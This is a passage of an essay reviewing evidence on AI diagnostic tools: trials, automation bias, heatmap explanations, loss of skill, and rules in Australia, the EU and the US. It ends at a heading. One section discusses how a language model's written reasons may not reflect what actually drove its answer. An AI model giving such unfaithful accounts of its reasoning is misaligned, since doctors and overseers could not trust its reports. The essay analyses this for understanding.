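The trials so far concern tools with narrow tasks. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), by contrast, uses language models to work towards any diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests one at a time. In 2025 Microsoft tested it on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It solved 85.5% of them in its most accurate setting, while 21 experienced doctors, who had to work unaided, solved about 20% of those they attempted.

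Even if the comparison with the doctors were fairer, this study would rank near the bottom of the ladder of evidence. The journal publishes cases because they are unusual and instructive, and every one has a definite answer. A doctor in a clinic sees many patients with no serious illness, so she also has to know how often a tool would send healthy people for needless tests, which can't be measured from these cases. When a doctor or the software asked for a test result missing from the published case, another language model invented a plausible one. The result is impressive for reasoning about written cases, but it isn't an estimate of accuracy in patients.

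Tests with doctors have produced smaller gains. Sánchez, who searched the literature up to August 2026, found only one randomised trial of language models in open-ended diagnosis, and it used written cases too. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so its own score was a poor guide to how well doctors performed with it.

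In 2025, Penda Health and OpenAI ran one of the largest tests in real care, covering almost 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics in Nairobi. A language model checked clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes, but left every decision to them. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. Patients in both groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards. The results are encouraging for primary care, where most complaints are mild, but they provide little evidence on whether a language model can be trusted with a suspected cancer or clot.

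### After a hospital starts using the tool

Even a successful trial tests one version of a tool at one time. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the Epic sepsis model because COVID-19 had changed the hospital's patients so much that the model was raising too many false alerts. The software had not changed. Staff noticed the problem because it was sudden and the alerts were a nuisance. A slow loss of sensitivity would be much harder to notice, because a tool gives no alert when it misses a patient.

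Manufacturers also change their products. MASAI used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). A hospital with the newer version would be using software that the trial had not tested. Under MASAI's rules, the hospital would send more cancers to a second radiologist, but not more of the interval cancers, which radiologists find hardest to see.

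Refusing every update isn't safe either. The Chinese stroke trial's researchers say their system may need constant updating to keep pace with treatment guidelines, and that it is uncertain whether the benefits will last, NeuroNews International reports. A reasonable compromise is to run each new version alongside the old one and examine the cases where they differ before doctors see the new version's answers.

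A tool's accuracy is harder to monitor once doctors act on its output. Suppose software predicts sepsis, a doctor gives antibiotics and the patient stays well. The alert may have saved her, or it may have been false, and her record looks the same in both cases. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* estimates what would have happened without the sepsis tool in 14,254 hospital stays, using models trained on 86,884 earlier stays from before clinicians could see the tool's output. The estimates depend on how good those models are. A hospital could instead hide the alerts for a small random group of patients, but that is hard to defend once staff believe the alerts save lives.

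A gradual loss of accuracy is especially hard to detect when a disease is rare. If the Dublin tool's sensitivity fell from about 66% to 50%, it would flag around 16 of the next 32 clots instead of 21. Even if sensitivity had not changed, chance would produce a count that low about one time in twenty, so the hospital could not be sure that the tool had become less accurate. By the time it had seen enough clots to be sure, perhaps a year later, the tool would have missed about 15 more than it would have at its original sensitivity. Hospitals that use the same software could notice the drop sooner by pooling their results, if each records the clots the tool missed as well as the ones it found.

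## Whether doctors catch the tool's errors

Testing and monitoring miss some errors, and hospitals usually count on a doctor to catch them. This safeguard works only if the doctor can tell a wrong answer from a right one and seeing the tool's answer doesn't distort her judgement.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one should have trusted one's own judgement or the evidence. A doctor may accept a false alarm, or overlook a disease because the tool did not flag it.

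### Wrong answers without explanations

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They also saw ratings that the researchers had made up but presented as the output of new AI software. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten ratings correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

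| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the harm. The correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column, and the radiologists may have been less careful because no patient would suffer from a mistake in the experiment. Real tools are also wrong less often, though rarer errors might be harder to catch once a radiologist is used to agreeing with the tool.

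In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI's false alarms swayed very experienced readers less than others. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), both with and without AI. The AI raised false alarms on some scans that had no aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the alarm. The share fell from 60% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among the very experienced. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

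Doctors can also be misled when a tool fails to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez cites, ten NHS readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included many such misses. In the much larger MASAI trial, cancers between screenings were probably no more common with AI, so false reassurance doesn't seem to have outweighed the tool's benefits there. False reassurance could matter more in Dublin, where the tool failed to flag about a third of the reported clots.

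### Time pressure, experience and training

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate. They had limited time for half the images. The AI improved their estimates overall, but they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other specialties had found rates of 6 to 11%.

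Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it made the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts relied more on the software's figure. Experts with more professional experience relied on it less.

Researchers can measure how far someone moves towards advice with this ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a general practitioner puts a patient's risk of cancer at 10%, sees an estimate of 30% from a tool and settles on 20%. She has given the tool's estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of general practitioners in which the average weight was about 0.54. Moving halfway can be reasonable, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. It becomes a bias if she moves just as far towards a figure she has good evidence against.

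Training may not be enough for doctors to catch the tool's errors. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Some could consult a language model that researchers had made give wrong advice in three of six written cases. They reasoned less accurately than those who could consult an unaltered model. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

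In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology. The physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own answers. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

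Doctors gave up a right answer in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%. But in the 48 decisions where the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, doctors gave up the right answer 17 times, or 35%. The 3% figure is useful to a hospital deciding whether the tool helps overall, but the 35% figure is closer to the risk for a patient whose doctor is right when the tool is wrong.

Doctors lost more correct answers in this experiment by making the opposite mistake. In 171 decisions the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right, and doctors kept their wrong answer in 61 of them. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of both automation bias and algorithm aversion. A hospital that trained its doctors only to be suspicious of AI might reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

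Doctors also defer to human experts. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

### The study of 457 clinicians

Many people who want explanations for serious diagnoses hope they will help doctors catch errors, because a doctor who sees that a tool has relied on the wrong part of an image should be able to reject its answer. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply the blood with enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide from it. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged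 how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw two cases without AI, then six with AI and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The predictions in three of the six AI cases came from a standard model, and those in the other three came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example of a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps of what had influenced the model and 231 to see its predictions alone.

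| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | baseline |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from the biased model was far larger than the benefit from the standard one. Heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, and even that could be due to chance, since the true effect could range from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

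The heatmaps did contain a clue, because for patients over 80 they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. But a clinician who sees a coloured patch over the bones still has to work out that the model is using weak bones as a sign of age, and age as a sign of pneumonia. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active.

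The clinicians were not radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better. The clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so practice may explain part of the small gain with the standard model, but it cannot explain the drop with the biased model.

A hospital could easily overlook this kind of harm. Suppose a model were biased for one patient in ten and otherwise behaved like the standard model. On these figures, clinicians' average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points (0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3), even though their accuracy for the affected patients would fall by about 11 points.

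### Other experiments with explanations

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% after seeing an AI prediction and 88.5% after also seeing a saliency map. The prediction clearly helped, but the extra gain from the map could be due to chance. The study was one of only eight, about 16% of those assessed, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

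Saliency maps helped in an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, which Hatherley and colleagues cite. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with the maps than with a black box's answers alone. With the maps, they were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

The maps may have helped more here because of the type of error. A lung lesion is in one place, so a radiologist can look under the coloured patch and judge whether a lesion is there. The biased pneumonia model had a general fault that no single spot on an X-ray could reveal. If this explanation is right, the patch on the embolism scan may well help the radiologist confirm or reject a clot, but it probably won't show that the model used a shortcut.

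Doctors' opinions of AI explanations are a poor guide to how well the explanations work. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people, mostly doctors and some medical students. 88% of them thought it important that AI explain its diagnosis. Yet half trusted false AI diagnoses, and heatmaps led to the most false answers. Participants preferred a box around the suspected disease with a written report, but 32% of their diagnoses with this method were false and another 20% were partly false.

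### The dispute over post hoc explanations

In 2021 Babic and colleagues called post hoc explanations "fool's gold". They argued that these methods only rationalise a black box's answer, so they satisfy a doctor's wish to understand it without giving her real understanding. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend such explanations, report findings that support the critics. In one study, the methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. In another, empty explanations were trusted about as much as genuine ones. In a third, explanations sometimes made automation bias worse.

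Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing how the model works. Like London, they note that the reasons human experts give may not match how they reached their judgements, yet doctors rely on them. Wang and Yin found that post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if the input changed. A doctor who can predict this has some grasp of what the output depends on, and could combine the explanation with information about how the developers designed and tested the tool.

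They accept that explanations can make doctors overconfident, but think designers can reduce the risk. For example, software could make doctors wait thirty seconds or record their own judgement before it shows its answer. These measures seem sensible but don't fully solve the problem. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the dermatologists all answered before seeing the model's answer, and they still gave up a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong.

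The experiments support Hatherley and colleagues' modest claim that post hoc explanations can help. Accuracy was slightly higher with explanations in both parts of Jabbour's study and among the neurosurgeons, and clearly higher in Senoner's study. But Babic and colleagues have the stronger case against using explanations as a safeguard for serious diagnoses. The most direct test of whether heatmaps protect doctors from being misled by a systematically biased model found no clear benefit. The comparison with human experts is also incomplete, because a radiologist can question a colleague, but not a heatmap, about a reason that looks wrong.

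*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes that experts verify AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of trying to explain them afterwards. For the disputed clot, this would mean ordering an angiogram rather than producing a better heatmap.

### Whether a language model's written reasons are its real reasons

A language model can produce reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences, but those sentences are also output from the model and may not solve the problem of the unexplained patch. Afroogh and colleagues call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately represents what the model computes, and a written argument can be medically sound without being faithful in this sense.

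Suppose a referral letter mentions that a senior doctor suspects a clot. A language model answers "pulmonary embolism" and cites the patient's fast pulse and recent surgery. Those are good reasons to suspect a clot, but the model may have based its answer on the senior doctor's opinion. Researchers could test this by deleting only that opinion from the letter and running the model again. If the answer changed, the written reasons left out something that influenced it.

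The medical studies mostly measure how written support affects doctors, not whether an explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. That is worrying, but an explanation full of medical errors could still accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

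Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians in their study whether the cited sources supported each of the model's answers. When the model was wrong and the doctor had first answered correctly, doctors who saw no support kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign the support at random, so doctors who already found the model's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. The result still suggests that references can make doctors more likely to accept a wrong answer.

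The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated them thought a source supported the model's answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. Checking the sources is therefore worthwhile, but it can't settle a serious diagnosis on its own.

A doctor can also check written reasons against the patient's records, as she would check a colleague's. If the reasons cite an abnormal pulse and the records show a normal one, she has found a mistake. But unless the reasons are faithful to how the tool reached its diagnosis, she can't tell whether the diagnosis depended on that mistake. Hatherley and colleagues describe a similar problem with a manager who says he is rejecting an upgrade for lack of money, when his real worry is how it would affect his job. The shortage is real and a good reason to reject the upgrade, but he would still reject it if the money arrived.

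### Doctor, tool and both together

It seems natural to expect a doctor with a tool to do better than either alone. This was true of clots on lung scans at the largest of the Xinjiang hospitals but not of two tests with language models:

| Task and measure | Doctors alone | Tool alone | Doctors with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clots on lung scans, sensitivity (Tudi and colleagues) | 87.3% | 80.7% | 95.3% |
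| Dermatology questions, accuracy (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Written diagnostic cases, median score (Sánchez, on the GPT-4 trial) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

The 87.5% follows from Chanda and colleagues' counts, which imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions.

Sánchez suggests that the difference comes from how easily a doctor can check the output. A radiologist can quickly inspect a marked artery. Checking a diagnosis of a complicated case takes nearly as much reasoning as making one, so doctors often can't tell when the model's answer is better than their own. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The tools also differed in how well they performed compared with the doctors, which could explain much of the pattern.

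Later trials are more favourable to doctors working with language models. *AI Consilium* reports one in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on managing patients' care, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial. A meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues found that, on average, language models improve doctors' performance on several measures of diagnosis. But the size of the benefit varied widely, and many of the studies were at risk of bias.

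### Deferring to the tool or keeping a veto

If a tool does better alone, a doctor who overrules it may do more harm than good. In the dermatology study there were 219 decisions in which either the doctor or the model, but not both, was right at first. Three policies would have given these results:

- Doctors always keep their first answer: 48 right.
- Doctors decide each case for themselves, as they did in the study: 141 right.
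- Doctors always follow the model: 171 right.

When doctors disagreed with the model and thought that none of the sources supported it, the model was still right in 50 of 75 cases. If these had been deadly diseases, letting doctors overrule the model would have led to deaths. This is the strongest evidence for something like the duty that Bjerring and Busch describe, to follow a better tool.

But that duty applies only when the doctor has no relevant information that the tool lacks. Here the doctor and the tool both had only the written question, whereas in a clinic a doctor can examine the patient or notice that a scan belongs to someone else.

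When doctors and a tool disagree, which of them is usually right also depends on the tool. The model was right in 78% of those 219 decisions, whereas in the NHS chest X-ray study experts agreed with only 18% of the nodule flags they reviewed. A hospital that made its doctors follow the X-ray tool would have sent thousands of people for unnecessary scans.

The history of the Epic sepsis model suggests that doctors would not notice if a tool began to fail. This weakens another argument for the veto, which assumes that they would. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they are badly placed to judge a tool's accuracy across a population. Monitoring protects against this kind of failure better than a veto does.

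Some tools already work without a doctor checking their results. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, an autonomous system correctly identified 87.2% of those with diabetic eye disease and 90.7% of those without it. Omitting this check is easier to accept for a screening test, which determines who should see a specialist, than for a decision to start a dangerous treatment.

A doctor should therefore keep her veto, but she should need a reason to use it. Information that the tool lacked, such as the result of an earlier biopsy, is a good reason. If she only has a different impression of the same scan, and the tool has usually been right in such disagreements, her impression should lead to another test rather than automatically prevail.

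### Loss of skill

Letting doctors overrule the tool does little good if they can no longer make the diagnosis themselves. Sánchez found only one study that directly measured whether AI weakens doctors' unaided skills. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before and 22.4% after.

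The doctors may have come to rely on the software to draw their attention to growths. But the study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so the patients may have differed or detection may have been falling anyway. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but one study in one country can't show that the effect lasts or occurs in other specialties.

AI also helps doctors find adenomas while it is switched on. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, it raised the share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always had a working tool might therefore accept some loss of unaided skill. That loss would matter if the software failed, or if a type of growth that the software missed became more common.

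Trainees may be more at risk because they have less skill. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why radiology residents changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the rating, some had noticed a finding they had missed, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Residents who become more confident without looking again don't get better at reading mammograms. Hospitals could have trainees and specialists read some scans without AI and check the results.

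### What to do when doctor and tool disagree

Suppose the hospital's records show that 30% of disputed flags like the one in the opening case turn out to be clots. The patient is stable, and blood thinners are worthwhile if the chance of a clot is above 10%.

Running the software again on the same scan would normally give the radiologist the same answer. A new scan of the same kind might help if movement or a streak caused the flag, but it would not help much if a lymph node did, because the node would still be there.

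She could ask a colleague to read the scan. Suppose the colleague would spot 60% of the clots that she had missed, and would correctly clear 95% of the scans without one. Alternatively, she could order an angiogram, which in the earlier example detected 90% of clots and cleared 95% of patients who had none. The chance of a clot would then be:

| Next step | If it indicates a clot | If it does not |
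|---|---|---|
| Second radiologist | 84% | 15% |
| Angiogram | 89% | 4% |

The angiogram is more useful than a second reading. If it is clear, she can safely withhold the drugs, whereas a clear second reading still leaves the chance of a clot above 10%, because two radiologists may both miss a clot that is hard to see on this scan. If she does ask a colleague, she should not mention the flag or her own opinion until the colleague has finished, since either could influence the reading.

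Sometimes a doctor suspects a serious condition that the tool rates as unlikely. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) describes a hypothetical 58-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department tired and mildly confused. The software rates her at low risk of sepsis, so staff delay a senior doctor's review, and hours later she goes into septic shock. The software relied heavily on pulse, which her beta blockers had kept down.

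A doctor who knew about the beta blockers would have a specific reason to reject the low score. Measuring the pulse again would repeat the error. A blood test for lactate, which often rises in severe sepsis, would give her evidence that doesn't depend on the pulse, and she could ask a senior doctor to see the patient despite the low score. If the patient was getting worse, she should probably start antibiotics before the results came back.

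If a hospital acts whenever either the doctor or the tool flags a disease, it will catch more cases but also raise more false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, doctors missed 30 of the 200 who were ill and the tool missed 10. Under this policy, the hospital would miss only about 2 if the doctors' and the tool's errors were unrelated. False alarms would rise to about 2,040, from 980 for the doctors alone or 1,176 for the tool alone. Doctors and tools often find the same cases difficult, so the real reduction in misses would be smaller.

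The more serious reading is usually a good reason to order a safe test. It can also justify treatment when delay is dangerous and the treatment is fairly safe, as with antibiotics for suspected sepsis.

The hospital should record the radiologist's first reading, the tool's answer and the final diagnosis, whatever she decides. After enough cases in which she and the tool disagree, the hospital could replace the assumed 30% with its own figure.

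## What the law requires and what patients want

Manufacturers usually have to satisfy a regulator before doctors use their diagnostic software. Regulators generally treat this software as a medical device and demand more evidence for it when its mistakes could do more harm. Greater potential harm only sometimes leads them to require an explanation of how the software reaches its conclusions.

### How regulators grade seriousness

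In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), where regulators from many countries coordinate their rules, published a grid for grading medical software. The rows describe the patient's situation, which is critical if an accurate or timely diagnosis is vital to prevent death or lasting disability. It is serious if accuracy matters mainly to avoid unnecessary procedures such as biopsies, or if timely treatment matters to limit irreversible harm. Otherwise it is non-serious.

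The columns describe how important the software's output is. Software counts as diagnosing or treating if somebody will act on its output immediately or soon. It counts as driving management if it helps a doctor reach a diagnosis or decides whose scan she reads first. It counts as informing management if it only offers options or background that nobody will act on straight away.

| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives management | Software informs management |
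|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV carries the most risk. A large clot in a lung artery counts as critical, so an embolism tool that prompts a radiologist to look again belongs in category III. If doctors start blood thinners because of its flag, the tool is in effect diagnosing, which is a category IV use. But the category depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so the software would stay in category III even if a radiologist began using it to diagnose.

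The critical row covers conditions that are both serious and urgent. Huntington's disease is fatal but seldom urgent, so a tool for it would probably fall in the serious row. The IMDRF says that risk also depends on how transparent the software's methods are and how easily users would notice a wrong answer, but its grid includes neither factor. An interpretable model and a black box with the same purpose therefore get the same category.

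Australia's device classes follow a similar pattern. According to RAPath's *Software & AI*, a guide to Australian rules, diagnostic software moves down one class if it only makes recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace their judgement. For the high-risk Class III, MinterEllison's *Innovation meets regulation* gives the example of software that lets the public analyse MRI results for serious heart conditions without a doctor.

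### Whether Australia bars black boxes

Prince and Savulescu are partly replying to regulators. They say Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) defines black-box AI as insufficiently transparent and therefore prohibits its approval for healthcare use. They cite a TGA page from 2024, whose wording may have changed since. The TGA's current rules contain no such ban.

The rules do treat black boxes differently in one respect, which is that opaque software cannot be exempt from inclusion in the register of devices that companies may sell in Australia. TGA's *Understanding clinical decision support system software regulation* sets three conditions for exempting decision-support software. The software must do nothing except support recommendations to health professionals, it must not analyse medical images or signals from other devices, and it must not replace a professional's judgement.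 The last condition requires that the doctor can understand and verify each recommendation, which rules out opaque software. Any software that uses AI to generate its recommendations is also ineligible for the exemption.

Doctors can still use a tool that loses the exemption, but its manufacturer must register it. In the TGA's examples, a tool that uses a published guideline to assess a patient's risk of blood clots is exempt, but a proprietary sepsis alarm isn't, because it monitors patients and doesn't show the calculations behind its alerts. The embolism tool analyses scans, so its manufacturer would have to register it even if a doctor could follow every step.

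To register an AI device, a manufacturer needs evidence that is "sufficiently transparent" to evaluate the product's safety and performance. The TGA asks how the developers designed, trained and tested the model, why they think the datasets were large enough, and which ages, sexes and ethnic groups the data covered. They must also justify applying the results to Australian patients and show how they have dealt with bias and loss of accuracy over time. A manufacturer could supply all of this for a network whose individual answers nobody can explain. The transparency requirement applies to the evidence about the tool, but Prince and Savulescu appear to have read it as applying to the tool's reasoning.

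The Medical Republic's *How the TGA can enable safe AI in healthcare* criticises the TGA for refusing the exemption to AI, a position the regulator reinforced in January 2026. It argues that most AI tools for clinicians leave the final decision to the clinician. That is a weak reason to let a manufacturer skip an assessment, because doctors often accept a tool's errors even when the final decision is theirs. The TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that some users check AI output less carefully after a brief trial period. It also found that digital scribes, which developers sell as software for summarising consultations, frequently propose diagnoses the clinician never made. Such scribes probably count as medical devices, and companies may be supplying them illegally. A tool used on patients without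 any assessment seems more dangerous than a registered black box.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most diagnostic AI in its high-risk group, because the software already needs an outside assessment under the EU's rules for medical devices. Under Article 13, developers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what its limits are and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. If the system has features that help to explain its output, the instructions must describe those too.

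Article 13 therefore mainly requires information about performance. "Interpret" could mean knowing what a score of 0.72 implies about a patient, or knowing why the system gave that score. The first reading fits better because explanatory features are optional. Berz notes that Article 11 separately requires developers to document a system's logic and main design choices. She also reports a concern that the Act's transparency rules often leave out clinicians, who may never see this documentation.

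Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but a narrower one than Prince and Savulescu's description suggests. It covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act. The list includes systems for emergency patient triage, but ordinary diagnostic devices count as high-risk under a different provision. A patient whom an AI triage system wrongly sent to the back of the queue could demand an explanation, but a patient wrongly flagged as having a clot probably could not. The hospital would have to explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision, but would not have to trace the network's calculations.

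These duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in another part of the Act, but it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect on triage before December 2027.

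### The American rules and urgent decisions

In December 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January. As in Australia, software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exclusion. To qualify, software must also let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

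American law therefore requires that doctors be able to review the basis of the software's advice only if the manufacturer wants to avoid having it regulated as a device. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, the FDA recommends meeting this condition with disclosures that include the inputs, a summary of how the developers built the algorithm, the data they used, the results of clinical validation and the known limitations. Much of this information describes the tool in general rather than explaining one patient's result.

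The FDA generally doesn't let software for urgent decisions use the exclusion, because a doctor has no time to review the basis of its advice. In the 2022 guidance, this restriction was part of a different condition. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA has moved the restriction without changing its approach and still hasn't defined "time-critical". Software that predicts whether a patient will have a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours remains a device, according to an FDA example quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider how automated a product is.

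The rule makes sense for black boxes because the regulator checks a tool's performance in advance when a doctor has no time to check its reasons. But the protection depends on the quality of that check. The FDA clears most AI devices because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and manufacturers can often show this with stored scans. Clearance is therefore much weaker evidence than the prospective trials London wants. Berz similarly thinks European and British approval marks give doctors less assurance than the approval of a drug.

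The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Explanation of the output | Information about the tool | Proof of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, exempt software | Required, so that a doctor can verify the advice | Required | No assessment before sale |
| Australia, registered device | Not required | Required | Required |
| EU, Article 13 | Only enough to interpret the output | Required | Accuracy stated here; other rules require the proof |
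| EU, Article 86 | AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Not required | Not required |
| US, excluded software | Required, so that a doctor can review the basis | Recommended | No FDA review |
| US, regulated device | No general requirement | Required | Required |

In Australia and the US, manufacturers can in effect either make simple software that doctors can check or submit evidence to a regulator. For software that analyses scans, they must submit the evidence.

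### Negligence when a doctor ignores the tool

A doctor may use a tool that a regulator has approved, but she must still decide when to believe it. If a patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the doctor acted reasonably. Berz examines this question in English law. Under a 1957 case, *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Under a 1997 case, *Bolitho*, the practice must also withstand logical scrutiny. A hospital could not defend ignoring a useful tool just by showing that other hospitals ignored it.

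Berz argues that a doctor is not automatically negligent for declining to defer to a statistically superior tool. A tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this one, and its average accuracy may not apply to this patient. The patient's lawyers would have to show that the tool's superiority was decisive in this case, and Berz thinks they can rarely do so.

She would recognise a duty to follow a tool's advice only under several conditions. The tool must have regulatory approval and suit the patient. A body such as NICE, which issues guidance to the NHS, must have endorsed it, or doctors must have come to accept its use as ordinary practice. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool made its recommendation. If so, the doctor needs a good reason to depart from the advice, such as evidence that the tool does badly on similar patients. A general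 feeling of unease would not be enough.

The last condition is the hardest to defend. Berz suggests that saliency maps and similar methods could meet it, but heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model in Jabbour's experiment. The condition also means that no doctor could have a duty to follow a truly unexplainable tool, even one that had proved right in nine of every ten disagreements. Blackman and Veerapen question whether due diligence requires explanations, comparing AI tools with clinical practice guidelines. A doctor can responsibly follow a guideline without working through all the evidence behind it if a competent body has done so. Endorsement by NICE could serve the same purpose for a black box.

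A doctor can also have a duty to investigate a flag without having a duty to believe it. Berz discusses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent if she fails to take a precaution although

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Berz says the calculation stalls when a tool is so opaque that nobody can estimate the risk in an individual case. But a hospital can estimate it from its own records. Suppose again that 30% of disputed flags are clots. Among 100 such patients, an angiogram would find 27 of the 30 clots. On the earlier invented figures, treating everyone with a positive scan would prevent about five deaths or disabilities and cause fewer than one serious bleed. A radiologist who knew this and ordered no scan would have difficulty defending herself, even if she had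 good reason to doubt the flag.

English courts have already questioned decisions not to use available diagnostic technology when a small chance of serious harm made it illogical not to refer the patient. The more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability needed to justify a precaution.

### Negligence when a doctor follows the tool

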